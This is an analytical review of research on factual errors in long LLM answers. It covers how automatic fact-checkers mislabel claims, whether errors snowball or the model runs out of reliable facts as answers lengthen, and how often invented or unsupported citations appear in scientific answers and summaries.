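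The study also tested automatic checkers against the final labels. SAFE passed only 40.6% of the sentences labeled as supported, and VeriScore passed 37.0%. Huang and colleagues explain that checkers relying on search snippets often default to "unsupported" when their search fails. The scoring made this worse, because a sentence failed if any of its claims failed. A checker with an independent 80% chance of accepting each true claim would pass only 41% of true sentences with four claims.

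DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, reads the whole report for context and uses the full documents it finds to answer detailed questions. It reached 87.2% accuracy with GPT-5 and 83.4% with GPT-4.1, compared with 55.9% for SAFE with GPT-4.1. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFact-Eval, because students had revised the labels after seeing its arguments. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim, so checking a report of 200 claims would cost over $230.

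### What claim counts leave out

Every claim in an answer can be true while the answer misleads. A summary of a drug trial could correctly report a fall in blood pressure, the dose and the number of patients, but omit that the researchers stopped the trial early because of liver damage. Its factual precision would be 100%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method for medical answers can't detect such omissions. Setting a target number of claims doesn't help either, because another correct detail about the patients would count as much as mentioning the liver damage.

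Jafari and colleagues try to measure omissions directly. Their program retrieves documents on the question, extracts the facts, rates each one for relevance and importance to the topic, and then checks how many the answer contains. Models covered the important facts better than the full list, but their recall was often very low. On one set of varied prompts, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2%. The quality of the list of expected facts depends on the documents the search finds, so this approach has the same retrieval problems as ordinary checkers.

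Weighting all claims equally also hides misleading emphasis. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) argues this and proposes scores that are more sensitive to errors in key claims. For example, an answer could give one sentence to the main finding of ten large trials and three paragraphs to a small study that disagrees. Each claim would pass, and the many claims about the small study would raise the answer's recall.

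When findings are disputed, the verdict depends on which paper the checker reads. SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene *CHEK2* is not associated with breast cancer. Huang and colleagues point out that the abstract behind the label reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but estimated roughly double the risk for a rare one, with a wide margin of error. Specialists generally regard *CHEK2* as moderately raising the risk. Another SciFact claim is that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events. An early study supported this, but later work with longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

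A checker that looks only at the cited paper would accept both claims, but one that searches the wider literature might reject both and lose points for disagreeing with the labels. When DeepFact-Eval disagreed with SciFact on 29 of 188 claims, experts attributed many of the disagreements to the labels and estimated its accuracy at 94.7% rather than 84.6%. A long review is more likely than a short answer to cover disputed findings, and a verdict of true or false can't show whether the review presented the dispute fairly.

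### How much of the gap measurement can explain

OpenAI reports error rates of about 1% on LongFact prompts, which shows that long answers don't necessarily produce many false alarms. A checker that rejected 8% of true claims would produce a much higher error rate, however accurate the model was, so OpenAI's checker must have rejected no more than about 1% of true claims. The web covers the subjects of these prompts well, which suggests that false alarms depend more on how hard the claims are to confirm than on how long the answer is.

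Measurement error could explain more of the high rates in Fan and colleagues' research conversations. Suppose that only 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims were actually bad and that the judge missed 30% of those. To produce the reported rate of 29.6%, the judge would have to reject 29% of the good claims. Under the same assumptions, it would have to reject more than half of GPT-5.2-thinking's good claims to produce that model's rate of 52.6%. A checker that relied on snippets might wrongly reject that many scientific claims, but the judge in this study could open full papers.

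DeepFact provides a separate estimate, based on specialists' audits of verdicts from systems that searched the wider literature. Leaving out the planted errors, 27% of the claims in its test set lacked support. This is higher than the rate for whole reports would be, because the researchers deliberately chose important and risky claims, and the reports came from 2025 systems. But the students were more likely to overlook errors than to invent them, at least on the hidden tests, so false alarms are unlikely to account for most of the gap between easy explanations and research reports.

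Uneven checking could easily produce a fall of only a few points in precision between short and long answers. Checking can also hide differences, because it doesn't count omissions or misleading emphasis.

Checking mistakes that average out in a benchmark can still harm training. Researchers can correct an average error rate if they know how often the checker is wrong, but a model in training learns from the verdicts on individual answers or claims. In the example with 4% false claims, nearly three out of four penalized claims would be true. If those were mostly obscure details, the model would learn to omit them or to replace them with general claims, which match many documents. Its measured precision would rise while its answers became less useful.

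## Why accuracy falls later in an answer: the experiments

Long answers tend to become less accurate as they go on. Min and colleagues saw this in biographies in 2023, and Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, devised a score for how clearly a biography divides into correct facts followed by incorrect ones. Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about the cause. Islam and colleagues asked small models for the same facts separately and in groups, and concluded that errors lead to more errors. Zhao and colleagues varied the length of GPT-4o's answers and concluded that the model mostly runs out of reliable knowledge.

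### The same facts asked singly and together

Islam and colleagues' test, SLAQ (Short-Long Form Alignment for Factual Question Answering), uses 3,000 facts from 600 Wikipedia articles, five from each. In one long question, they ask the model to discuss the Punic Wars, covering when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the renowned Carthaginian general in the second war was, and what he famously crossed Italy with. They also ask the model each of the five questions in its own session.

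OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions, and the researchers checked them by hand and corrected about 2%. They tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each fact right or wrong against a reference answer. It agreed with a human marker on 92% of the short answers and about 95% of the long ones.

Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right, whether asked about them separately or together. All but the two weakest, which had a billion parameters each, did better on separate questions. For roughly three quarters of the facts, the model was either right in both formats or wrong in both, and more often wrong. Most errors in the grouped answers were therefore on facts the model also got wrong when asked about them alone.

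In the grouped answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, or about five percentage points per fact. At that pace, accuracy would reach zero by the eleventh fact, so the decline must level off in longer lists. Islam and colleagues suggest that keeping track of several requests puts a growing load on the model.

The experiment tested the effect of the order of requests, not the length of the answer, and the answers were short. The marker counted a fact as wrong if the answer left it out, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from omissions, which are failures of recall and not hallucinations.

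### Streaks without any influence between answers

The models' right and wrong answers came in runs. Islam and colleagues report that accuracy was 45% after a correct answer and 57% after four in a row, but 30% after a wrong answer and 24% after three in a row. They interpret this as momentum, in which each success or error makes another more likely, and connect it to snowballing.

But half of the topics in SLAQ come from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, and a mixture of easy and hard topics produces streaks by itself. Suppose that a model answers 70% of questions correctly on half the topics and 10% on the other half, and that no answer affects any other. Four correct answers in a row almost guarantee that the topic is an easy one:

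0.7^4 / (0.7^4 + 0.1^4) = 99.96%

The fifth answer then has about a 70% chance of being right. After three errors, the chance that the topic is easy is only 0.3^3 / (0.3^3 + 0.9^3), or 3.6%, so the next answer has about a 12% chance of being right. These changes are larger than the ones in SLAQ. A mixture with less extreme accuracies, 60% and 20%, comes close to the published figures.

| Preceding answers | Topics at 70% and 10% | Topics at 60% and 20% | SLAQ |
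|---|---|---|---|
| Last one wrong | 25% | 33% | 30% |
| Last one right | 63% | 50% | 45% |
| Last four right | 70% | 60% | 57% |
| Last three wrong | 12% | 24% | 24% |

The milder mixture is within five points of SLAQ in every row, although it contains no momentum. Its overall accuracy of 40% is also close to SLAQ's, which averages about 41% across the five positions if the decline is even. Real topics don't fall into two groups, and pooling strong and weak models would create further streaks. The streaks are therefore not evidence that errors spread in these answers, though they may have.

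Islam and colleagues could test this with data they already have. A model that answers five questions in five separate sessions can't be influenced by its earlier answers. If the separate answers on each topic show streaks as strong as those in the grouped answers, the topics explain the streaks. If the grouped answers show stronger streaks, the difference would be a better measure of how much earlier answers influence later ones.

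### Whether the later questions were harder

The fall from 51.3% to 30.1% is open to a similar objection, because the order of the five questions was fixed. A language model that reads an article and writes five questions may well start with the most prominent fact and end with a minor one. Wikipedia articles also put basic facts first. The order doesn't always run from easy to hard, since in the Punic Wars example the elephants are probably the best-known fact of the five. But even a modest tendency to put harder questions later, across 600 topics, could account for much of the decline.

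Islam and colleagues could also settle this by reporting accuracy on the separate questions by position. If the fifth question is also 21 points harder than the first when asked alone, grouping doesn't contribute to the fall. If all five are equally hard alone, and models get the first fact in a group right as often as when asked for it separately, they should score about ten points higher on separate questions than on grouped ones. A new experiment could test this by shuffling the order of the facts in each group.

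Some questions also depend on earlier ones. A model that names the wrong Carthaginian general will probably also be wrong about what he crossed Italy with. Comparing these pairs of questions with unrelated pairs would show whether errors spread mainly when a later fact builds on an earlier one.

Islam and colleagues also examined the internals of four Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 240 facts. They switched off the models' components one at a time and measured how much each change weakened the correct answer. They found a small set of components that could restore at least 90% of its strength. The sets for the separate and grouped answers overlapped slightly more when both answers were right than when only one was (0.316 versus 0.272, where 1 means identical sets). Using such similarities, they could predict with about 78% accuracy whether both answers were right, compared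 with 50% for guessing.

This result fits the idea that a grouped question sometimes fails to trigger the recall that a direct question does. However, every mismatched pair contained a wrong answer, so the result may show only that right and wrong answers have different internal causes. The analysis did not compare early positions with late ones.

### GPT-4o at five lengths

To test the effect of length, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus and the Crab Nebula. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words, and scored the answers with their checker, BAFE.

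Precision in the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the other descriptions it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. The error rate in the biographies therefore rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains nearly nine times as many errors as a 100-word one, compared with five times as many if the error rate had stayed constant. The larger number of claims thus explains over half of the increase in errors, and lower accuracy per claim explains the rest.

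### An early step instead of a steady decline

These averages cover whole answers, so they understate how much less accurate the added text is. Zhao and colleagues don't estimate the accuracy of the added text, but their published figures allow a rough calculation. It assumes that claims are spread evenly over the words and that a longer answer begins much like a short one. The last 400 words of a 500-word biography then have a precision of:

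(5 × 90.5% − 94.5%) / 4 = 89.5%

The result for 200 words makes it possible to divide the biography further.

| Part of the biography | Implied precision |
|---|---|
| Words 1 to 100 | 94.5% |
| Words 101 to 200 | 89.9% |
| Words 201 to 500 | 89.4% |

Nearly all of the drop in accuracy comes right after the first 100 words, and the later text stays about 90% accurate. If precision had fallen by the same amount with every additional 100 words, the published figures for 100 and 500 words would put a 200-word biography at 93.5%. The measured figure was 92.2%, close to the 92.0% expected from a single early drop. For the other subjects, the same method gives 98.1% for the first 100 words and 96.6% for the rest.

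A separate measurement by Zhao and colleagues supports this. In biographies that GPT-4o wrote at its default length, precision was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% in all the text after the first. The model seems to run out of widely repeated facts about a person almost at once.

The assumption about even spacing matters little. If the first 100 words contained twice as many claims per word as the rest, the later text would still be about 88% or 89% accurate throughout. The assumption about similar beginnings is weaker. The 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru has him serving as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010, but the 200-word version puts his appointment in 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as false. The longer answer therefore changed a fact from the shorter one as well as adding less certain facts.

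Errors in image captions can follow other patterns. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) reports that the first sentence of a caption is less likely to be wrong than later ones, perhaps because it describes the whole picture, and that errors become less common again after the sixth sentence, where captions often turn to closing remarks. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports a steady rise in captions from LLaVA-1.5, an older model. The share of claims that mention an object missing from the picture was 6.7% for the first claim, 10.5% for the second, 13.6% for the third and 19.9% from the fourth onward. Both studies measured how errors vary with position, but a model describing a picture is given its source, so its errors may have different causes from those of a model relying on memory.

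### Four tests of the cause

Zhao and colleagues mainly used the biographies to test three explanations: that earlier errors lead to later ones, that a long preceding text lowers accuracy regardless of its content, and that the model runs out of reliable facts.

They first looked for clusters of errors within each answer. They wrote each biography as a series of zeros and ones, with a one for every unsupported claim, and calculated the correlation between each value and the value k places later:

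r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_(t+k) − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the value for claim t and x̄ is the average for that biography. Subtracting this average keeps a person's general obscurity from making errors look connected, which was the problem with SLAQ's streaks. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero at greater distances. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo and for GPT-4o's descriptions of the other subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between neighbouring claims reached 0.18.

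Even the correlation of 0.1 may overstate how much one claim affects the next, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence, and one mistake about a film can make several claims about it false. But the test could miss a lasting effect. If a first mistake permanently raised the error rate from 2% to 10%, the correlation between distant claims would be only about 0.03.

To test this more directly, Zhao and colleagues changed the first sentence of each biography and let GPT-4o continue from there. In their example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

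| Precision | Original opening | Altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All text after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The later text didn't get worse, and GPT-4o sometimes corrected the planted error. After an opening that placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati, it described his long-running show on a Cleveland station. It also left out his date of birth, which it had got wrong in the original version. Omissions like this may explain the slight rise in precision, since the altered biographies contained about 59 later claims on average instead of 60.

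The test is less sensitive than it looks, because the original biographies also contained mistakes. With an error rate of about 9%, spread evenly, some four in five of their later claims would already follow one of the model's own errors. Planting an error could therefore change whether a claim followed a mistake for only about one later claim in five. If any earlier mistake added eight percentage points to the later error rate, planting one would lower overall precision by about 1.6 points. With some 11,000 later claims in each condition, the researchers would probably have noticed a drop of that size, but they would probably have missed the effect if a mistake added only two points.

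The third test varied the amount of preceding text. GPT-4o wrote a section of between 100 and 500 words about a person's early life, followed by 200 words about their career. The career section was 92.5% accurate after the shortest early-life section and 92.3% accurate after the longest, which was about 400 words. When the first section covered the person's private life instead, accuracy rose slightly with its length, from 92.5% to 92.8%. So a claim isn't less accurate just because it comes after several hundred words.

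Finally, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write either 400 words on one part of a person's life, such as early life, or 200 words on each of two parts. They combined the answers so that both conditions had the same number of words on each part. Covering two parts raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points for every pair. Precision rose from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career, and from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and private life.

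If the first half of a 400-word section is as accurate as a 200-word section, its second half is about five points less accurate than its first, twice the overall gap between the two lengths. This is the best evidence for facts exhaustion. It can be reconciled with the flat precision of general biographies after the first 100 words, because a general biography moves from childhood to career to later life, and each new part brings its own familiar facts. A model that must write at length about one part can't move on to another when it runs out of familiar facts.

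The subject of a section can also matter more than its position. Career sections were about 92% accurate even when they came second. If they were equally accurate in the comparison of one part with two, the 200-word early-life sections must have been only about 84% accurate, although half of them came first. Little reliable information exists about many people's childhoods, but the model still wrote full-length sections about them. Its answer about the actor Doug Sheehan, for example, mentions growing up in the "vibrant and culturally rich environment" of Southern California. BAFE may also reject some true but obscure details of this kind, so a small part of the apparent exhaustion could come from errors in checking.

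### A birth date is not a premise

The planted errors were mostly details that almost nothing else in a biography depends on, such as whether someone was born on July 13 or July 14. They therefore tested whether a mistake makes the model generally careless, but hardly tested whether a false premise leads it to false conclusions. A scientific explanation has many premises. If an answer expands an acronym wrongly, as in the BVI noise example, the later text may describe the physics of the wrong phenomenon.

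Zhao and colleagues also ran all their length experiments on one model from 2024, which had no access to the literature. Their 140 other subjects include 54 from science, technology, mathematics and medicine, but every test of the cause except the correlation test used only biographies. They acknowledge that their checker may not cover specialist knowledge found in scientific papers. Their results give good reason to doubt that errors spread widely in factual descriptions, but results for scientific reasoning could be quite different.

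### Evidence from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the length experiment on a leading 2026 model, but several newer studies test parts of the explanation. In the most relevant one, *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) put 200 SimpleQA questions to GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and the smaller ALLaM-2-7B. They collected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced this first error with the correct fact and let the model continue.

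When the researchers replaced a wrong fact with the correct one, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing it with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much. Among the 97 answers they could compare, 55% had no later errors after the correct fact and 61% had none after the new wrong one, a difference well within chance. This makes the drop weaker evidence that mistakes spread. The continuations were about 29 words long in every condition, so the models weren't avoiding errors by writing less.

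Correcting the fact therefore had no detectable effect beyond that of changing the text. One possible reason is that any change breaks the chain of claims that the model had built on the original fact. Another is that Sadi and colleagues selected answers in which the model had already elaborated on a mistake, so a fresh continuation would probably contain fewer errors whatever the change.

The models also lacked the knowledge to do better. When asked the same questions separately, they answered only 2 of the 111 correctly, but in the snowballing experiments the models often had the knowledge they needed. Sadi and colleagues propose repeating their test with questions that each model can answer correctly on its own, which would show whether a mistake can stop a model from using knowledge it has. Their study did not vary the length of answers.

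Mistakes in the preceding text can also strongly affect a model's answer when it returns to the same problem. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on hard multiple-choice science questions after showing them wrong answers, either as suggestions from the user or as the model's own earlier answers. When the models then chose wrongly, they repeated one of those mistakes over 75% of the time. If the conversation contained one mistake and the question had three wrong options, a wrong option picked at random would match the mistake a third of the time. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one.

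Recognizing the mistake doesn't always help. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models faulty drafts of solutions to the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse with a faulty draft than without one, even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Models in the Nemotron family partly recovered, and some did better than they had without a draft. A model that notices a false premise halfway through an explanation might therefore still be influenced by it, though these puzzles involve reasoning rather than recall.

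Models that reason before answering now handle long sequences of steps much better. Sinha and colleagues tested how many numbers a model could look up and add in one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, while large models that had to answer directly managed no more than six. Because the task supplied every number, the result shows that a strong model can carry out a long procedure accurately, but not that it can recall 2,000 facts.

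The closest 2026 evidence on scientific writing is a correlation between longer conclusions and lower factual precision. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models and research agents on medical questions taken from Cochrane reviews, which summarize the evidence from many trials, without giving them access to the reviews themselves. Longer conclusions also had higher recall.

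Facts exhaustion predicts this result, but the models chose their own lengths, so a question with conflicting evidence may lead to both a longer conclusion and more errors. Jung and colleagues also measured precision against the Cochrane review alone, so a true claim on a point the review doesn't cover would count as unsupported. Longer conclusions have more room for such claims, so their precision could fall even if every added claim were true.

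### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would use scientific questions and change the length, the order of topics and the opening separately. The researchers would choose subjects on which the model can answer the component questions correctly when asked alone. They would then have it continue from four versions of the same opening paragraph. For the question of why the sky is blue, these could be:

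| Opening | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Air scatters short wavelengths more strongly | The ordinary fall in accuracy |
| Reworded but still correct | The same claim in different words | Whether any change to the text matters |
| A false detail | A wrong year for one of Rayleigh's papers | Whether mistakes make the model careless |
| A false premise | Air scatters long wavelengths more strongly | Whether later claims follow from the mistake |

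If accuracy fell only after the false premise, errors would be spreading through the argument. If it fell after both kinds of error, the model would be following a pattern of mistakes, as in the arithmetic experiments on self-conditioning. If it fell equally after every opening as answers grew longer, facts exhaustion would be the better explanation. The experiment needs the reworded opening because Sadi and colleagues found that even a new error can improve what follows.

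Each version would need to be tested at several lengths, such as 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, with the subtopics in random order so that the obscure ones didn't always come last. Specialists would check the later claims without knowing the condition or where each claim appeared in the answer.

An experiment would need about 640 independent claims per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in precision from 95% to 91%. Testing four openings at four lengths makes 16 conditions, or just over 10,000 claims. The two postgraduates who checked claims for Fan and colleagues got through about 12 an hour. At that rate, the checking would take about 850 hours.

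## Which errors grow with length in scientific answers

An error rate for a whole answer combines several kinds of mistake, some of which may not become more common as the answer gets longer. A model that writes at length about a drug might get more references wrong but exaggerate less, because it has room to mention the dose and the patients. The best direct evidence on how length affects errors comes from summaries of scientific papers, which models write with the source text provided. Most other errors are only inferred to grow with length.

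| Error | Example | Evidence of growth with length in science |
|---|---|---|
| Reference failure | A citation of a paper that does not exist | Inference only |
| Content-grounding failure | Rayleigh's 1871 paper as the source for the role of air molecules | Measurements in summaries, inference for cited answers |
| Unverifiable detail | "Haze removes 14% of the sky's blue light", when no source gives a figure | A correlation in medical conclusions |
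| Overclaim | "The drug works", when the trial tested one dose for 26 weeks | None, and the effect could go either way |

### Labels for scientific errors

Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*, divide the errors into finer categories. They work for the publisher Elsevier, whose research assistant Scopus AI answers questions using up to 20 abstracts. They took 488 questions based on real user queries, extracted 4,592 claims from the answers, and had specialists compare each claim with the abstracts.

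| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Supported | An abstract clearly supports the claim and none contradicts it |
| Related but unverifiable | The abstracts cover the topic but not this point |
| Unrelated and unverifiable | The abstracts are about something else |
| Wrong entity | The claim names the wrong person, place, organization or product |
| Wrong number | The claim gives a different figure |
| Opposite | The claim reverses what an abstract says |
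| Missing information | The claim leaves out a condition that changes the meaning |
| Misinterpretation | The claim overstates or understates a finding, or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow |

The share of claims under each label doesn't show how common the errors are in practice, because the team had a language model insert errors into 65% of the claims. User feedback gives a rough idea of what readers notice. In 136 responses, the most common complaint was that an answer missed the main concept (35%), followed by factual mistakes and excessive generality (21% each). A model that avoided errors by leaving out details could therefore still annoy readers by being too general. Li and colleagues did not measure answer length or the position of claims.

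### Invented references

HalluHard, a benchmark Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests references in long answers. It has 950 opening questions in law, medicine, research and coding. A language model generated the 250 research questions from the abstracts of papers published by 2023, so that the tested models' training data could have included them. Half of the papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had between 5 and 30. One question is about how survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event, deals with people whose outcome is unknown. After each answer, another language model generates a natural follow-up question based on the conversation, until the tested model has given three answers.

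To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 of the research questions and checked five randomly chosen claims from each answer. For each claim, an automatic judge searched for the cited work, opened web pages and PDFs, and extracted up to about 1,500 words of relevant text. It then assessed whether the reference was correct and whether the work's content supported the claim. Two postgraduates also checked claims by hand. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content verdicts, while they agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively.

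The share of claims with a faulty reference fell with web search, from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. A reference could be counted as faulty even if the paper existed. The judge rejected one reference to a real physics paper because it gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, although a human annotator accepted it.

HalluHard can't show whether references get worse as an answer goes on. It checks the same number of claims from short and long answers, and it reports results by conversation turn, not by position within an answer. Three of its other results provide indirect evidence on the question.

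Models sometimes repeated their own wrong references. The researchers counted how many wrong references from the first answer to a research question reappeared in later turns of the conversation.

| Model, without search | Wrong references in first answers | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20%) |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 (13%) |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 (9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (4%) |

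When a model repeats a wrong reference, the mistake has clearly spread, but at least four in five wrong references appeared only once. Models must therefore have made most of their later errors independently of earlier ones.

In the second result, Fan and colleagues varied how much two models reasoned before answering legal questions. More reasoning led to longer answers with more references. In the claims that the judge checked, Claude Opus 4.5 cited 734 different authorities at low effort and 1,073 at high effort, yet its hallucination rate hardly changed (46.2% and 44.8%), as the simple view predicts. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the extra reasoning may have prevented errors that the extra length would otherwise have caused.

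The third result is that models declined to answer far more often on Fan and colleagues' 350 short questions about obscure and invented items than in long answers. Some of the questions asked for the authors, year, journal or DOI (a permanent identifier) of a little-cited paper, which are much the same details a model must supply when it cites a paper. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 decline more often, especially on obscure papers, but made DeepSeek's model decline less often.

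The number of reference failures almost certainly grows with the number of references. The failure rate may grow too if a model cites famous works first and obscure ones later, but none of these tests measured that.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. Some titles are untraceable because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the study measured how much the share of untraceable titles had risen since before ChatGPT. It estimates that 2025 papers contain 146,932 invented references, based on extending the trend up to August through the end of the year. In August, the increase amounted to 0.27% of references in the biomedical collection PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly holds social science preprints.

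Few papers have mostly invented references. The growth came largely from papers in which at most a tenth of the references were untraceable. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern at computational linguistics conferences, where the number of papers with invented references rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. Most of these papers had only a few.

These figures indicate how widespread the errors are, but not whether they increase with length. Authors choose which of a model's suggestions to keep, so the audits count only the errors that got past them. Journals catch few of these. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues traced biology preprints to their published versions, 85% of the invented references were still there.

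The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports an audit in which review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers. Reviews are long, but they also cite more, and the extra references could explain the whole difference if the 57% refers to the share of papers affected. At a rate of 0.27% per reference, a paper with 40 references would contain 0.1 invented ones on average, and a review with 200 would contain 0.5.

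The audits also give different rates of invented references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found at least one invented reference for every 458 biomedical papers in 2025 and for every 277 in early 2026. The estimate by Zhao, Wang and colleagues implies roughly one for every seven papers in PubMed Central. The *Lancet* study checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it would have missed invented references that had neither.

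### Claims that the cited work does not support

Web search does much less to ensure that a cited paper supports the claim. The table gives HalluHard's results for research questions as percentages of all claims checked. A faulty reference nearly always also counts as a content-grounding failure, because the judge has no verified work to compare with the claim. The last column subtracts reference failures from all failures to remove this overlap.

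| Model | Reference failures | Content-grounding failures | Either failure | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |

With search, GPT-5.2-thinking made far fewer reference errors, but nearly half of its claims still cited a real work that didn't support them. Readers may find these errors harder to catch than invented references, because looking up the title doesn't expose them. Search reduced both kinds of error for Claude Opus 4.5. Overall failure rates were similar on questions based on medical guidelines, where search reduced them from 85.6% to 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

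Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differed because they chose different sources. GPT more often cited research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models couldn't open from their search results. Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often. Its lower error rate may therefore come partly from citing pages that are easier for a model to read but less useful to someone who wants the original research.

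Current failure rates are probably lower than those in the table, because all of these models came out in the second half of 2025 and their developers have since released stronger ones. Failures were already becoming less common from one version to the next. Without search, GPT-5-thinking failed on 87.3% of research claims and GPT-5.2-thinking on 75.3%.

A claim can fail content grounding and still be true. One model cited a 2006 book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on helping physics students who are stuck, including questions such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The judge rejected the claim because the book contained the general advice but not the sample questions. The advice may still be good, and the human annotators accepted the citation. Another claim, that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, was both unsupported and false, because the cited paper requires answers that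 don't change over time.

Under the judge's instructions, the cited work must support every part of a claim, which is one way these failures could grow with detail. If each part independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a claim with four parts passes 66% of the time. A model that lengthens its answer by adding a dose, a date and a sample size to each sentence would therefore fail more often, even if it cited the same papers.

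Fan and colleagues blame self-conditioning for the rise in failures in later turns of the research, medical and legal conversations, but the questions also changed. In coding, where follow-up questions tended to narrow the task, errors became less common. Follow-up questions about research may instead ask for finer details than the opening question did, in which case facts exhaustion would also explain the rise. The researchers could separate these explanations by asking the third question at the start of a new conversation.

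### Summaries of papers

A model summarizing a paper doesn't need to recall facts, so a fall in accuracy can't come from gaps in its memory. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of both length and position in such summaries. They gave four small models documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and asked for either a short summary of 100 to 200 words or a long one, whose target length rose with the document's to as much as 2,000 words. A program split each summary into atomic claims, compared each claim with every piece of the source, and scored the best match between 0 and 1. The average of these scores, called the faithfulness score, measures how well the source supports the claims. It doesn't measure whether the claims are true, and it isn't the percentage of claims that the source supports.

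The most striking result came from Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of the longest medical papers in the PubMed database, where faithfulness had fallen below 0.5 by the 45th sentence. Probably only a few summaries were that long, so this figure may be less reliable than the averages for larger parts of the text. The next table combines the published averages for Llama's summaries of documents with 5,000 to 8,000 tokens, for which the long summaries had a target of at least 1,000 words.

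| Source and length of summary | First four fifths | Last fifth | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, short | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| PubMed, long | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| arXiv, short | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| arXiv, long | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Longer summaries were slightly less faithful overall, by two or three hundredths of a point. The last fifth of a summary was less faithful than the rest by a larger margin, even in short summaries. This drop seems to depend more on being near the end than on how much text the model has already written. On Wikipedia articles of about 7,000 tokens, Llama's short summaries averaged 279 words and its long ones 834. If its summaries of papers were about as long, the short ones became less faithful after about 220 words, when the long ones were still close to their best.

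One possible reason is that summaries often end with general remarks about what a study means. A remark that combines findings from several parts of a paper may be correct but score low because it matches no single part well. To test this, Yang and colleagues looked at human-written summaries of news stories and found that faithfulness dipped in the middle and recovered at the end. This suggests that endings aren't always less faithful, but people may end news summaries differently from how a model ends a summary of a medical paper.

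Not every model showed the fall. In Mistral 7B's long summaries, the last fifth was usually about as faithful as the rest, and sometimes slightly more so. Yang and colleagues tested Mistral only on Wikipedia articles, so its results on scientific papers could differ. They link the difference between Llama and Mistral to attention, the mechanism by which a model gives more weight to some parts of the preceding text than to others. Llama gave more weight to its own earlier sentences as the summary went on, while Mistral did not. Comparing two models can't establish that this caused the difference in faithfulness.

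The researchers also discarded long summaries in which a model repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, which happened often. Users of these models would have seen those summaries, so the scores may make the long summaries look better than they were. All four models are small and old by current standards.

### Details that no source confirms

Long answers contain many claims that cite no specific source. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of length on precision only for general subjects. The closest result in science is the correlation Jung and colleagues found in medical conclusions, which may partly reflect true statements that the Cochrane reviews didn't cover.

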